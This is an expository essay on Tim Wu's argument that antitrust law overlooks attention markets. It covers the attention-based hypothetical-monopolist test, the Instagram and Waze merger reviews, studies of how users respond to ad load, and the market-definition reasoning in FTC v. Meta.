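# Tim Wu's "Blind Spot: The Attention Economy and the Law" and antitrust for algorithmic markets

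## Wu's argument that antitrust law overlooks markets in attention

Antitrust law, which most countries call competition law, forbids companies to monopolize a market by unfair means and lets governments block mergers that would weaken competition. Its tools measure prices, revenues, and profit margins. Yet many of the largest companies of the past two decades charge users nothing and earn their revenue by showing them advertisements.

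Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks antitrust officials have handled such companies badly. Wu coined the term "net neutrality" and once worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce US antitrust law. According to Columbia Law School's *Paying (for) Attention*, his book *The Attention Merchants* (2016) starts from the premise that attention has become the currency of the digital world.

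Wu applied that premise to antitrust in *Attention markets & the law*, a draft that circulated in March 2017. The finished article, *Blind Spot* (2019), appeared in volume 82 of the *Antitrust Law Journal*, pages 771 to 806. Its consumer-protection half is about advertising that people cannot escape, and its antitrust half is about companies that give products away while competing for attention. Wu's modest stated aim was to encourage economists and agencies to develop workable models, and he offered the beginnings of one.

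### How antitrust officials normally find a market

An antitrust case usually starts by defining the relevant market, meaning the set of products that users treat as close enough substitutes to constrain each other's prices or quality. This definition strongly affects how dominant a company looks. A company that sells 80 percent of a city's cinema tickets looks dominant if the market is cinemas, but tiny if the market includes every way to spend an evening.

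Economists define a market with the hypothetical-monopolist test. They ask whether a single firm that owned a whole group of products would profit from a small but significant and non-transitory increase in price, or SSNIP, commonly 5 percent. Suppose a city's cinemas charge $10 a ticket, spend $4 on each extra customer and together sell 100,000 tickets a month. A single owner would earn $600,000 a month over those costs. At $10.50, each ticket would bring in $6.50 over cost, so the owner would earn more as long as about 92,300 customers stayed. If fewer than about 7,700 would leave for streaming or the theater, cinemas are a market of their own. If more would leave, economists add the closest substitute to the group and run the test again. Some customers always leave when prices rise, so the test depends on whether the increase is profitable, as Auer (2022) stressed in *Attention Markets*.

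Once officials have defined a market, they can ask who has monopoly power in it, meaning the power to profit by charging well above the competitive price or by offering quality well below the competitive level. The usual evidence is a large market share protected by obstacles to new entrants. In a merger review, officials ask whether the two companies sell in the same market and how much competition the merger would eliminate.

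This test does not work when the price is zero, because 5 percent of zero is zero. Testing a one-dollar charge instead does not help, since any increase from zero is infinitely large in percentage terms and turns a free product into a paid one. Some theorists concluded that without prices there can be no market, and so no market power. Newman's *Antitrust in Zero-Price Markets* (2015) set out to refute them, and Wu took up the same problem four years later.

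### The attention broker

Wu's argument centers on the attention broker, a firm that attracts attention with free or cheap content or services and resells it to advertisers. His examples of pure brokers include Facebook, Instagram, Google, Bing, BuzzFeed and the television networks CBS and NBC, and he put the attention industry's worldwide revenue at about $500 billion a year. De Bijl also uses the term for Google, Meta and TikTok in *Externalities in the attention economy*, a post on the Dutch competition authority's website, and counts data buyers and groups that want to sway public debate among the brokers' real customers.

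A broker gives users entertainment, news, a map or a search result in exchange for their time, and sells a portion of that time to advertisers. Economists call such a business a two-sided platform because it serves two groups and a change for one affects the other. The link between them is the ad load, the share of what a user sees, or of the time a user spends, that is advertising. A broker that raises its ad load has more to sell to advertisers but gives users a worse deal. The money price stays at zero, but the quality-adjusted price, which is what a user gives up for a product after allowing for how good it is, goes up.

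This is why Wu wants officials to treat time as the currency on the user side. He worries that the word "free" or the analysis of two-sided markets will confuse judges and make them lose sight of users. He points to *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required courts to weigh both sides of a credit card network together.

Measuring attention in time also changes which companies look like rivals. A person's day is finite, and one broker cannot resell a minute spent with another, so a photo app and a social network can compete even though an official comparing their features might conclude that they don't. The economists Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti, writing on VoxEU, add that young platforms often carry no advertising because they are still gathering users, so two companies can look unconnected on the advertising side merely because one is older.

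### Facebook and Instagram

Wu's most frequent example is Facebook's $1 billion purchase of Instagram in 2012. Instagram combined a camera app with a network for sharing photos by phone, and it had drawn 30 million users in eighteen months. In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), Wu describes it as the most likely challenger to Facebook, which was then weak on mobile phones.

Britain's Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which then reviewed mergers, cleared Facebook's purchase of Instagram on August 14 in *Facebook / Instagram Inc* (2012). As Wu summarizes the OFT's reasoning, Facebook had no important photo-taking app, so it did not compete with Instagram for consumers, and Instagram had no advertising revenue, so it did not compete with Facebook for advertisers. Wu found the result absurd, because teenagers were already moving from Facebook to Instagram.

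Eight days later the FTC (2012) closed its own investigation by a vote of five to none. Prat and Valletti write that the American officials also began with camera apps and found enough competition from rivals such as Camera+ and Hipstamatic. The FTC's public notice contains no reasons, however, and Wu wrote in 2018 that the American analysis was still secret. His criticism of the reasoning therefore rests on the British decision.

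Prat and Valletti also tried to show how a merger review based on attention might work. In their model, an established company tries to keep shoppers from hearing about a new competitor by outbidding it for advertising space. This costs more when shoppers use several platforms with separate owners. A merger of platforms that share many users makes it cheaper, and shoppers end up with less choice and higher prices. Using a 2016 Pew survey of more than 4,500 Americans, Prat and Valletti compared the three possible pairings of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. Merging Facebook with Instagram did the most harm because those two had the largest overlap in users. The calculation relies on an idealized form of targeted advertising and on data from four years after Facebook bought Instagram, but it shows that officials could have looked at users' habits instead of the apps' features. In the model,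 though, people are harmed as shoppers rather than by seeing more ads.

### Google and Waze

Google's purchase of Waze in June 2013, for $966 million, is a harder case for Wu. Waze was an Israeli navigation app that built its maps and traffic reports from data its drivers supplied. *The Curse of Bigness* calls the deal a fairly blatant "merger to monopoly". The British decision, the Office of Fair Trading's *Completed acquisition by Motorola Mobility Holding (Google, Inc.) of Waze Mobile Limited* (2013), records in detail how officials thought about a free product, and it shows that they overlooked less than the title "Blind Spot" suggests.

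The companies argued that the OFT had no jurisdiction because free apps are not an economic activity. The OFT disagreed, reasoning that a business need only aim to make money, since otherwise every loss-making start-up would escape review. It measured the companies' position by downloads instead of sales. It described navigation apps as two-sided platforms whose owners compete for users "and hence advertisers", and often build an audience long before they earn anything from it. The OFT looked for harm in the form of slower innovation and poorer quality.

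The officials cleared the deal on the facts. Google had perhaps more than half of the supply of turn-by-turn navigation on British phones, and Apple Maps had up to 30 percent. Waze was among the most popular of the rest, but the officials judged its British maps too thin and its community of drivers too small to constrain Google. They doubted that it had reached the scale at which more drivers improve the maps and better maps attract more drivers. They considered Apple Maps, which came preinstalled on iPhones, the stronger constraint. This reasoning is questionable because Apple Maps ran only on Apple devices, and most users could not switch to it without buying another phone. The officials answered in a footnote that competition between handsets would spread improvements from one platform to the other.

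Some of what Wu asks for is still missing. The Office of Fair Trading noted that Google and Waze overlapped in advertising but did not analyze that overlap separately. Its published text also has no measure of the time drivers gave to each app and no discussion of how much advertising they would tolerate. Wu would have first asked whether Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps are substitutes in the market for attention, and then whether something as different as streaming video competes for the same attention. It is far from clear that this would have changed the outcome in Britain, where the Office of Fair Trading had already treated the three apps as competitors of varying strength. It could have made a difference in the United States, because the British officials thought the market was probably national and accepted that Waze's data was good in some American cities. The FTC contacted Google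 about the purchase, according to Mobile World Live, but the deal stood.

### Why the deals went through, and whether it was too late

In the opinion piece *The case for breaking up Facebook and Instagram*, Wu wrote that the Obama administration's enforcers "blew it" because their standards focused too heavily on consumer prices. In a 2018 interview with The Ringer, he also pointed to officials' attitudes, saying the administration had an extremely positive view of technology companies and was too afraid of making a mistake. These explanations suggest different remedies, since a better test would help officials who lack one but do little about officials' reluctance to bring a case.

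Instagram had 30 million users to Facebook's roughly 900 million, so its share of attention, measured in hours, would probably have looked small too. To block the deal, officials would have had to predict what Instagram might become. Wu accepts this. The same opinion piece asks regulators to make reasonable predictions about future competitors and to protect "mavericks" that threaten an incumbent, and neither request depends on counting attention. Few people made that prediction in 2012. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group skeptical of tougher enforcement, almost no one had antitrust concerns about the acquisition at the time.

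Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2019), which had replaced the OFT, later published a review of both decisions that it had commissioned from Lear, an Italian economic consultancy. Lear found the analysis of advertising incomplete in both cases but stressed, according to Simmons & Simmons' *CMA publishes digital merger retrospective and calls for views*, that such gaps were properly visible only in hindsight. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, noted that Lear had identified no clear harm to competition and had even pointed to some significant benefits. Andrea Coscelli, the CMA's chief executive, was later more critical. PYMNTS reported that he called the Instagram and WhatsApp deals "merger control gone wrong" and said that Instagram had given Facebook an unforeseen advantage.

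Wu argued that an American agency could still challenge the acquisitions with the benefit of hindsight, either under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which covers mergers that may substantially lessen competition, or under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers monopolization. He cited a 1957 Supreme Court decision that let the government challenge the chemical company du Pont's purchases of General Motors stock about three decades after they were made. The FTC had also left itself free to act later. According to Mallesons' *Federal Trade Commission allows Facebook's Instagram acquisition to go ahead* (2012), the agency told Facebook and Instagram in its closing letters not to read the closure as a finding that they had broken no law.

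Wu thinks waiting might even help. Officials reviewing a merger beforehand have to forecast its effects, but years later they can check whether it made the companies more efficient, or whether advertising prices rose, ad load grew or privacy got worse. The blog post *Competition law and the attention economy* reproduced a draft containing this passage in September 2018, more than two years before the FTC sued Facebook over Instagram and WhatsApp in December 2020.

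### What earlier writers had already said

Others had noticed the problem before Wu. In his footnotes, he cites Newman, as well as Michal Gal and Daniel Rubinfeld, whose *The Hidden Costs of Free Goods* had appeared in the same journal in 2016.

Newman had already done much of the legal groundwork. He argued that "free" products are not free, because customers give attention, information or both in exchange for them, and that these exchanges count as "trade" under the antitrust statutes. He drew on contract law, where several courts had accepted attention or information as the consideration that makes a bargain binding. His main example was radio. After Congress relaxed the limits on station ownership in 1996, a wave of mergers left many local markets concentrated or under a single owner. The Justice Department reviewed hundreds of these deals and, by Newman's account, never analyzed whether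 they might harm listeners. He cites later research as evidence that listeners then faced monopoly overcharges in attention. His *Attention Capitalism* (2026) goes well beyond antitrust. It surveys how property law and other general laws of trade have treated the exchange of attention, and rejects the idea that market forces alone made attention markets grow.

Others had claimed before Wu that users give attention in place of money. Wu added the broker as the unit of analysis and proposed defining the consumer market by time. In his opinion piece, he credits the economist David Evans with the point that user time, not price, is the relevant metric. But Evans had stressed how widely online businesses compete for people's limited attention, which makes any one of them look less powerful. Newman objected that this emphasis overlooks how a monopolist on the user side could extract more attention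 than competition would allow.

Wu borrows his measure from Evans and shares Newman's worry, and the two are hard to combine. Auer accuses proponents of attention markets of inconsistency, because they treat everything that competes for attention as a rival when they want to stop a merger, then define the market narrowly when they want to show that a firm dominates it. The criticism has some merit. If Facebook and Instagram were competing for the same spare minutes in 2012, so were television and video games. Wu responds by relying on substitution, under which products belong in the same market only if people would readily move their time between them. He proposed testing this by imagining an increase in advertising instead of an increase in price.

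## Defining a market when users pay with time

Wu calls this test the attentional SSNIP, or A-SSNIP. It works like the ordinary hypothetical-monopolist test, but with an increase in advertising instead of price. For example, an official might suppose that one firm owns all the navigation apps on a phone, adds a small amount of advertising to them and keeps it there for a year. The official then estimates how much time users would move to other products, and whether the firm would still earn more than before. If it would, navigation apps are a market; if not, the official widens the group and repeats the test.

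Wu's example, which Auer quotes, is a 5-second advertisement before a mobile map. If people accept the delay and don't switch to streaming video or some other use of their attention, mobile maps are a market. This wording leaves out profit, which decides the ordinary test. It also leaves open what counts as a small increase. A map without ads starts from zero, so a percentage increase can't be calculated and the official has to choose a number of seconds. Five seconds is trivial for a driver who opens the map once before an hour's journey, but it would add 50% to each check for a pedestrian who looks at the map for ten seconds at every corner.

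### A worked example

The calculation is simpler for an app that already carries ads. Suppose people use an app for 60 minutes a day and ads take up 20 percent of that time, or 12 minutes. The owner raises the ad load by 5 percent, from 20 to 21 percent. If daily use stays the same, users see 12.6 minutes of ads and 47.4 minutes of content, down from 48. If use falls by 4.8 percent, to about 57.1 minutes, users see 12 minutes of ads again, so at constant ad prices the owner breaks even. The owner profits if use falls by less.

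A field experiment on Facebook gives some idea of how far use would fall. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) studied 1,810 American adults who installed a Chrome browser extension. They recruited participants through Facebook ads, to exclude anyone who blocked ads there, and told them only that the study was about social media. The extension recorded what participants did for six weeks before the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. It then hid almost every ad for 413 people, while 414 others saw Facebook as usual. Another 538 people saw ads that Facebook had chosen for somebody else, and their 445 controls went through the same technical procedure but kept their own ads.

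At the start, about one in eight items in the feed was an ad. Hiding ads cut the ad load by 82 percent, yet time on Facebook rose by only 6 percent, or 0.65 minutes a day. That increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was in two others that reduced the influence of extreme users. People also looked at 9 percent more posts and comments. The effects were similar over nineteen weeks, and the researchers found no significant change in the payment people wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks.

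If the percentage response is the same at every level of advertising, these figures imply that 5 percent more ads would reduce use by about 0.2 percent. If use falls in a straight line as ads increase, the reduction is closer to 0.35 percent. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened when Facebook ended an ad-free trial for some users, and its results give some support to the straight line. Even the highest estimate from the browser experiment implies a reduction of only 0.8 percent. In the illustration, a 0.2 percent fall in use would leave users seeing nearly 12.6 minutes of ads, so the increase would be profitable unless ad prices fell by about 4.6 percent.

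The experiment is an imperfect substitute for an A-SSNIP. It removed ads instead of adding them, and it covered only browsing on a computer (about eleven minutes a day). It also changed what a few hundred people saw while their friends' feeds stayed the same. Even so, the response would have to be many times larger to reach 4.8 percent.

### Why one app can look like a whole market

This calculation can be applied to a single app. If Facebook alone could profit from showing 5 percent more ads, Facebook would be a market by itself, with a 100 percent share. An official could reach the same result for almost any app whose users tolerate ads. A small response may mean that people have nowhere better to go, or that they hardly notice one more ad. The browser experiment doesn't settle the matter. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found little sign that hiding Facebook's ads drew time away from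 other social networks, but few people changed their habits enough for such a shift to show.

It is also odd that Facebook has not already added the extra ads. Goodman and colleagues, who worked for Meta in its case against the FTC, calculated that Facebook and Instagram would carry seven to ten times as many ads as they do if only individual users' reactions and a constant cost per ad mattered.

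Part of the explanation is that people use Facebook because their friends do. When everyone sees more ads, each person who cuts back makes the site less interesting for others. Meta estimated internally that this makes the total loss of time 50 percent larger. People also learn to ignore ads, and Meta estimated that 1 percent more ads reduces the average click rate by about 0.2 percent. With both estimates and the straight-line response, the owner's gain in the illustration falls from about 4.6 percent to 3.4 percent.

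The gain also depends on advertisers. The best-matched ads already fill the existing slots, so additional ones are less relevant and sell for less, and advertisers may also value extra space less as they get more of it. If the price of a click fell by a further 3.3 percent, the gain in the illustration would vanish. Goodman and colleagues had no direct measure of this response, so they inferred it by assuming that Meta had already chosen its most profitable ad load. That assumption is reasonable for modeling the company, but it would fix the result of an A-SSNIP for a single company in advance, because a firm already at its most profitable ad load cannot gain by changing it.

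### Evidence from YouTube

Viewers of individual YouTube videos react more strongly. Lam (2024), in *Advertising-funded Attention Markets and Antitrust*, collected data on 3.5 million videos from 10,107 English-language channels with more than a million subscribers each. Some ads were "ad-rolls", which YouTube inserts and viewers can usually skip after five seconds. Others were "sponsor-reads", in which the creator delivers a sponsor's message.

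Popular videos may attract more ads, so simply comparing the views of videos with more and fewer ads would be misleading. For ad-rolls, Lam compared videos just above and just below the length at which YouTube allows ads in the middle of a video. The two groups should be similar, except that the longer videos are more likely to contain such ads. For sponsor-reads, he used changes in advertisers' budgets over time, which affect whether a creator gets a sponsor but should not otherwise affect how many people watch. He found that one more ad-roll reduces a video's views by about 14 percent, and a sponsor-read reduces them by about 11 percent.

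These numbers look much larger than Facebook's, but going from two ad-rolls to three is a 50 percent increase in a video's ads. If views then fell by 14 percent, the creator would still show 29 percent more ads in total. If each further ad also cut views by 14 percent, adding ads would raise the creator's revenue up to the seventh, at constant ad prices. A viewer who gives up on one video may also open another on YouTube, so Lam's estimates are better evidence of competition between videos than of whether YouTube as a whole is a market. To judge that, an official would need to know how many of the lost viewers left the site.

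The gap between ad-rolls and sponsor-reads suggests that the kind of advertising matters as well as the amount. The Facebook experiment also suggests this. Among people who saw ads meant for somebody else, time on the site eventually fell by 13 percent, a bigger change than the one caused by hiding most of the ads. A test that counts only minutes of advertising would not have detected the effect of mismatched ads, since the number of ads stayed the same.

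Newman's *Antitrust in Attention Markets* proposes a variant of the test that replaces the increase in price with a small but significant and non-transitory increase in cost, or SSNIC. The cost is the attention that people give up, so the imaginary owner may make ads more intrusive or distracting as well as longer or more frequent. In Newman's example, the only two radio stations in a city plan to merge, and an official asks whether a single owner would burden listeners with more advertising. He thinks the test suits digital companies even better, because they routinely show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. An official could ask for the results of tests that varied the ad load. But Facebook already sets different ad loads for different people, so an average from such a test may hide large differences among users.

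### What a 5 percent increase means

In the Technology Policy Institute's *Competition Analysis in the Attention Economy*, the institute's president, economist Scott Wallsten, supports Wu's basic idea but points out a difficulty with treating time as money. When a product is free, the time a user spends on it is both the price and the quantity consumed, so an official cannot raise the price and see how the quantity changes.

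Using the ad load avoids this problem, since the official can change the share of time that goes to ads and observe total use. But it is still unclear what should rise by 5 percent. In the illustration, the quantity of ads per hour rose by 5 percent, but the time a user needed to get through one minute of content rose only from 75 seconds to about 76, or 1.3 percent. To raise that time by 5 percent, the owner would have to increase the ad load to almost 24 percent, and could lose 16 percent of use before the change became unprofitable. Officials with identical data could therefore test very different increases and define different markets. Wallsten adds that viewers may learn something from an ad or enjoy it, so an official would need to allow for the fact that time spent on ads is not purely a burden.

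He also made a rough calculation from an industry experiment on video ad length, though he could not check the experiment's design. Making an ad 10 percent longer reduced the share of viewers who finished it by about 1.4 percent. This is another sign that people tolerate advertising, although finishing an ad is different from continuing to use the service.

Auer argues that economists studying a two-sided market must distinguish the total price a platform charges both groups from the way it divides that total between them. The ordinary test raises the total, but adding ads while holding their price constant changes the division. Since a platform has presumably already chosen the division that suits it best, Auer expects this second test to find increases unprofitable even where a firm has market power, which would make markets look too broad. He suggests that more ads on YouTube would probably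 reduce Google's revenue by flooding the advertising market.

Adding ads lowers revenue only if ad prices fall by a larger proportion than the number of ads rises. In the Facebook illustration, the threshold was about 4.6 percent. An official can address Auer's point by letting ad prices respond and counting profit from users and advertisers together, as Goodman and colleagues do in their model. The A-SSNIP then becomes a larger exercise and needs good data on advertisers. The user-only version also tends to make the opposite error from the one Auer fears, by finding that a single app is a market.

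Newman rejects the premise that companies like Google and Facebook are two-sided platforms. He sees them as links in a supply chain, like a distributor that buys beer from a brewer and sells it to shops. He argues that people produce attention and trade it to these companies for a service, and the companies then sell the attention to advertisers. A payment card network is different because cardholders and merchants buy different services from it, and nothing passes from one group through the network to the other. If courts accepted this argument, they would have less reason to apply the *American Express* decision to attention brokers, and plaintiffs could base a case on harm to users alone.

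Newman's scheme is useful for that legal question, but most of Auer's economic argument still holds. A beer distributor that buys more beer must find buyers for it and may have to cut its price. However the law classifies attention, a company that extracts more of it must also find advertisers to buy it and may have to charge them less.

Auer also argues that the test has no proper starting point. In an ordinary market, economists can use the cost of making a product as a guide to its competitive price. Competition between two-sided platforms might eliminate excess profits, but economists cannot tell from theory how many ads users would then see. The objection is weaker for a merger, because officials can start from the current ad load and ask whether the deal would increase it. It is stronger in a monopolization case, where the current ad load may already reflect the company's power and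 officials who start there risk the Cellophane fallacy.

### How widely companies compete for attention

The choice of products to include can matter even more than the size of the increase. In *Attention Rivalry among Online Platforms and Its Implications for Antitrust Analysis*, Evans (2013) argued that officials should look at competition for attention itself and presume that online businesses compete for it whatever products they offer. Google funded the research. Evans pointed to Pinterest, a site for collecting and sharing images, where 23.5 million American visitors spent about 17.5 million hours in August 2012, roughly two years after it began, hours that must have come from something else. He also found that only 13 of the 50 American websites where people spent the most time in September 2002 were still in the top 50 ten years later.

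Evans accepted that differences between attention businesses could give some of them market power, and he did not conclude that officials should leave them alone. He also warned that officials who compare only product features may miss real competition between dissimilar products, which is close to Wu's complaint about Instagram. But Evans's evidence concerns what happens when a more attractive product appears, while the A-SSNIP is about whether a site can add ads this year without losing many users. A site may be able to do that even if it is vulnerable over several years to a new rival like Pinterest.

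Wallsten's calculations at the Technology Policy Institute show how much measured concentration depends on how the market is defined. He measured concentration among social networks with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares, using daily minutes in place of sales. The market was unconcentrated when he defined it as all leisure time. When he narrowed it to leisure time spent online, it was highly concentrated in 2017 by the thresholds that American agencies then used. TikTok's arrival lowered the index for this narrower market by about 1,050 points within a year.

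Newman objects that the broad view confuses what people pay with what they are buying. Theaters, grocery stores and nightclubs all compete for money, but nobody puts them in one market for that reason. He compares attention to labor. A restaurant looking for a cook and a hospital looking for a brain surgeon both want workers, but few workers could take either job. The comparison also shows how a company might have more power over users than over advertisers. A factory can be the only realistic employer in a remote town while competing with hundreds of others to sell what it makes. Similarly, a search engine with few substitutes for users may still have many rivals for advertising budgets.

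This is a good answer to the claim that every use of time belongs in one market, but it doesn't show where to draw the boundaries between markets. The analogy with money is also limited, because an evening's free time is a much tighter limit than a month's income, and people may give up a game for a social network even though the two serve different purposes.

### Practical indicators and the Merger Guidelines

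Newman would often do without a numerical test. American courts have long used what lawyers call practical indicia, such as a product's characteristics and uses, whether people in the industry recognize a distinct line of business, and whether companies watch and respond to each other. None of these requires a price. Newman also distrusts numerical tests because opposing economists in antitrust cases often use the same data to reach whichever conclusion helps their client.

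Auer thinks these indicators invite arbitrary decisions. Instagram and TikTok are alike in some ways and different in others, and listing their features does not show how much competition from one constrains the other. He also notes that people who favor tougher enforcement objected when officials used functional differences to conclude that Facebook and Instagram did not compete. Companies' records of which rivals they feared and how they responded are better evidence than a comparison of features, because they bear directly on competition. But managers also worry about distant threats, so the records should be combined with some measure of how many users would switch.

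American merger policy allows both methods. In 2022, as Auer reports, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on how new guidelines should treat mergers involving competition for attention. Under their December 2023 Merger Guidelines, officials may apply the hypothetical-monopolist test with a price increase or another worsening of terms, such as lower quality or poorer service. Heavier advertising fits that description. Officials may also define a market from practical indicators. In February 2025, after the change of administration, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told the agency's staff that the guidelines remained in effect.

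The guidelines keep 5 percent as the usual figure for prices, but for other terms the size of a "small but significant" change depends on the industry and how its companies compete. An official testing an app with a 20 percent ad load would therefore have to justify choosing 21 percent, 24 percent or another figure. Courts would not have to accept that choice, because the guidelines do not bind them.

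## Measuring market power: the FTC's case against Meta

Time can be used to measure a market's concentration as well as to define the market. Wallsten calculated a concentration index from users' minutes for the Technology Policy Institute. On this index, a monopoly would score 10,000, or 100 squared, and three apps with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the minutes would score 3,800. If a newcomer then took a fifth of everyone's time, the score would fall to about 2,800. The actual index fell by a similar amount, about 1,050 points, after TikTok arrived, which moved online leisure from "highly" to "moderately" concentrated.

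Wallsten counted Facebook and Instagram as one company and compared it with TikTok, Snapchat, Twitter and LinkedIn, but his data did not include YouTube. He also cautioned that TikTok's growth alone does not prove that the time users spend on it came from Facebook. The central questions in *FTC v. Meta Platforms*, the fullest trial so far of how to measure power over free products, became which apps to count and whether users move between them.

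The FTC accused Meta, Facebook's parent company, of keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram and the messaging service WhatsApp. The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small service called MeWe. Meta said it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard more than six weeks of testimony in the spring of 2025 and ruled for Meta on November 18, giving his reasons in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

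### Wu's part in the case, and the cost of waiting

Wu helped bring the case about. He prepared a presentation with Scott Hemphill, a law professor at New York University, and Chris Hughes, a Facebook cofounder who had come to favor breaking up the company. In it, they urged enforcers to act, outlined a lawsuit, and recommended whom the FTC should subpoena and what to ask. Hemphill took the presentation to the FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general. The FTC opened its investigation a week after meeting Hemphill and later hired him as an expert witness.

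Because of this, Boasberg doubted that Hemphill had weighed the evidence objectively, and compared his testimony to that of a lawyer for the agency. But he did not reject Hemphill's opinions for that reason alone, and addressed them on their merits.

The FTC's delay in challenging Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram hurt its case. Wu had suggested that waiting might help, because officials could judge a merger by its results. But the FTC sought an injunction under a statute that covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and Judge Boasberg read it as requiring proof that Meta had monopoly power at the time of trial. He allowed that personal social networking might have been a separate market in 2012, or even when the FTC sued in 2020. By 2025, friends' content accounted for only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they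 spent on Instagram. They spent most of the rest watching videos that an algorithm had picked from strangers' accounts.

### A test for free apps

Boasberg adapted the hypothetical-monopolist test to products without a price. He asked whether a firm that controlled both Facebook and Instagram would maximize its profit by making them about 5 percent worse than they would be under competition, for example by adding ads. If too many users would respond by shifting time to TikTok, TikTok belongs in the market.

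This test is close to Wu's A-SSNIP, but it covers any loss of quality and starts from competitive conditions. Boasberg relied on the Merger Guidelines for it and mentioned Wu only in connection with the presentation. He also reasoned that the test can fail even if users don't abandon an app. Almost everyone already has these apps and pays nothing for them, so the companies compete over which app people open in a spare moment and how long they stay.

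### What users did when an app became costly or disappeared

The evidence Boasberg found most useful came from John List, an economist Meta hired. List recruited 6,000 people and tracked their phone use for four weeks. For the next four weeks, he paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from either Facebook or Instagram, and paid a control group a fixed weekly sum. The people paid to cut back reduced their use of that app by about two-thirds.

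YouTube gained more time than any other app in both groups. A popular app might gain time just because people use it a lot, so List divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of phone time before the payments began. An app that had 10 percent of a person's time and received 20 percent of the freed time would score 2. A score well above 1 suggests people turn to the app specifically as a replacement.

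| App that gained time | People paid to cut Facebook | People paid to cut Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

These scores created a problem for the FTC, which had included Snapchat in the market and left out two apps that scored higher. They also show that people giving up Facebook turned to Instagram more distinctively than to anything else, which somewhat supports the FTC's concern about one company owning both.

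Several outages also suggested that people switch between Meta's apps and TikTok or YouTube. When Meta's apps went down for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most time and YouTube came second. Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok, although raw gains like these tend to be bigger for larger apps. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58 or 72 percent more than on earlier weekends, depending on the data source, and Facebook 10 or 12 percent more. A 90-minute YouTube outage in 2018 raised time on Facebook by 7 percent.

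India's ban on TikTok in 2020 lasted much longer. List compared India with a synthetic control, an average of other countries weighted to match India's usage before the ban. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook, while the control showed no change. Time on Instagram rose by 150 percent in India and about 25 percent in the control. Instagram introduced its own short videos that year, so some of its growth may have occurred because it had become a closer substitute for TikTok.

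Boasberg conceded that "none of this empirical evidence is a SSNIP test." Bans and outages remove a product instead of making it slightly worse, and the outages and payments were temporary. He still thought the pattern was clear enough, especially since Meta had spent billions of dollars responding to TikTok and the FTC had offered no measurements of substitution of its own.

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favors vigorous enforcement, points out that even the payment experiment tested too large a change. List agreed under cross-examination that $4 an hour was a 12 percent price increase, implying that he valued an hour at about $33. If use fell in proportion, a 5 percent increase would reduce use by about 28 percent. That loss would make most attempts to exploit users unprofitable, even after allowing for time that moved to Meta's other app.

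The result is very different when the 5 percent is applied to advertising. Facebook keeps a small group of users who see no ads, and they spend only 7 percent more time on it than other users do. That is close to the 6 percent in the browser experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, and both figures imply that 5 percent more ads would reduce use by well under 1 percent. Facebook's users therefore seem ready to leave if the 5 percent applies to the value of their time, but very unlikely to leave if it applies to the number of ads. These calculations are crude, and a cash reward is much more noticeable than an extra ad, but they show that "5 percent worse" is not yet a usable standard. Boasberg avoided the problem by weighing the evidence as a whole.

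### Why more ads did not prove monopoly power

The FTC also tried to prove Meta's power directly, without relying on market shares. It argued that Meta had raised the quality-adjusted price of its apps by showing more ads. The ad load in Facebook's mobile feed tripled between 2014 and 2022.

Boasberg agreed that people dislike ads, and noted that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called ad load a "tax". But Boasberg thought the dislike was slight. Meta estimated that cutting teenagers' ad load by 80 percent would make them use Facebook only 3 percent more often. When European regulators made the company offer ad-free subscriptions, fewer than 0.01 percent of users bought one.

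He gave two reasons why a higher ad load did not show that the quality-adjusted price had risen. The apps had gained many features over the same years, and the ads themselves had become more relevant, as suggested by the rising share of users who bought something after seeing one. He also reasoned that Meta had presumably always shown as many ads as was profitable, so it could profit from showing more only if each ad had become less of a burden to users.

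That last argument is weak. The most profitable ad load can also rise because advertisers will pay more or because users have fewer alternatives. The argument also fits poorly with Boasberg's account, later in the opinion, of how Meta introduces products. He writes that Meta keeps ads scarce while a new product is gaining users and adds more afterward, and that once the mobile app was established, Meta "squeezed it for all it was worth". On that account, the early ad load was below what users would have tolerated, and Meta could raise it without improving the ads. Still, the FTC had to prove its case, and it had no estimate of the quality-adjusted price that competition would have produced. Without one, a rising ad load is compatible with either monopoly or an improving product.

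### Meta's share of users' time

Boasberg then measured shares of the market he had defined, which contained Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, MeWe, TikTok and YouTube. He considered time spent the best single measure. Counting users would count the same person repeatedly, because most people use several of these apps, and would treat two minutes on Instagram as equal to two hours on TikTok. Time also determines how many ads an app can show, and the companies usually track their own positions by it. He acknowledged that measuring time exaggerates the importance of video apps, because watching a video takes longer than looking at a photo, and he checked the results against numbers of users.

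Meta had about 30 percent of the time users spent in the market, far too little for a monopoly under earlier court decisions. Boasberg called YouTube's inclusion "more debatable" than TikTok's, so he also calculated shares without YouTube. By Hemphill's figures, Meta then had 54 percent of the time, 59 percent of monthly users and 62 percent of daily users. Meta's share of time was only 42 percent in an outside firm's data, but Boasberg gave that data less weight because of its known inaccuracies.

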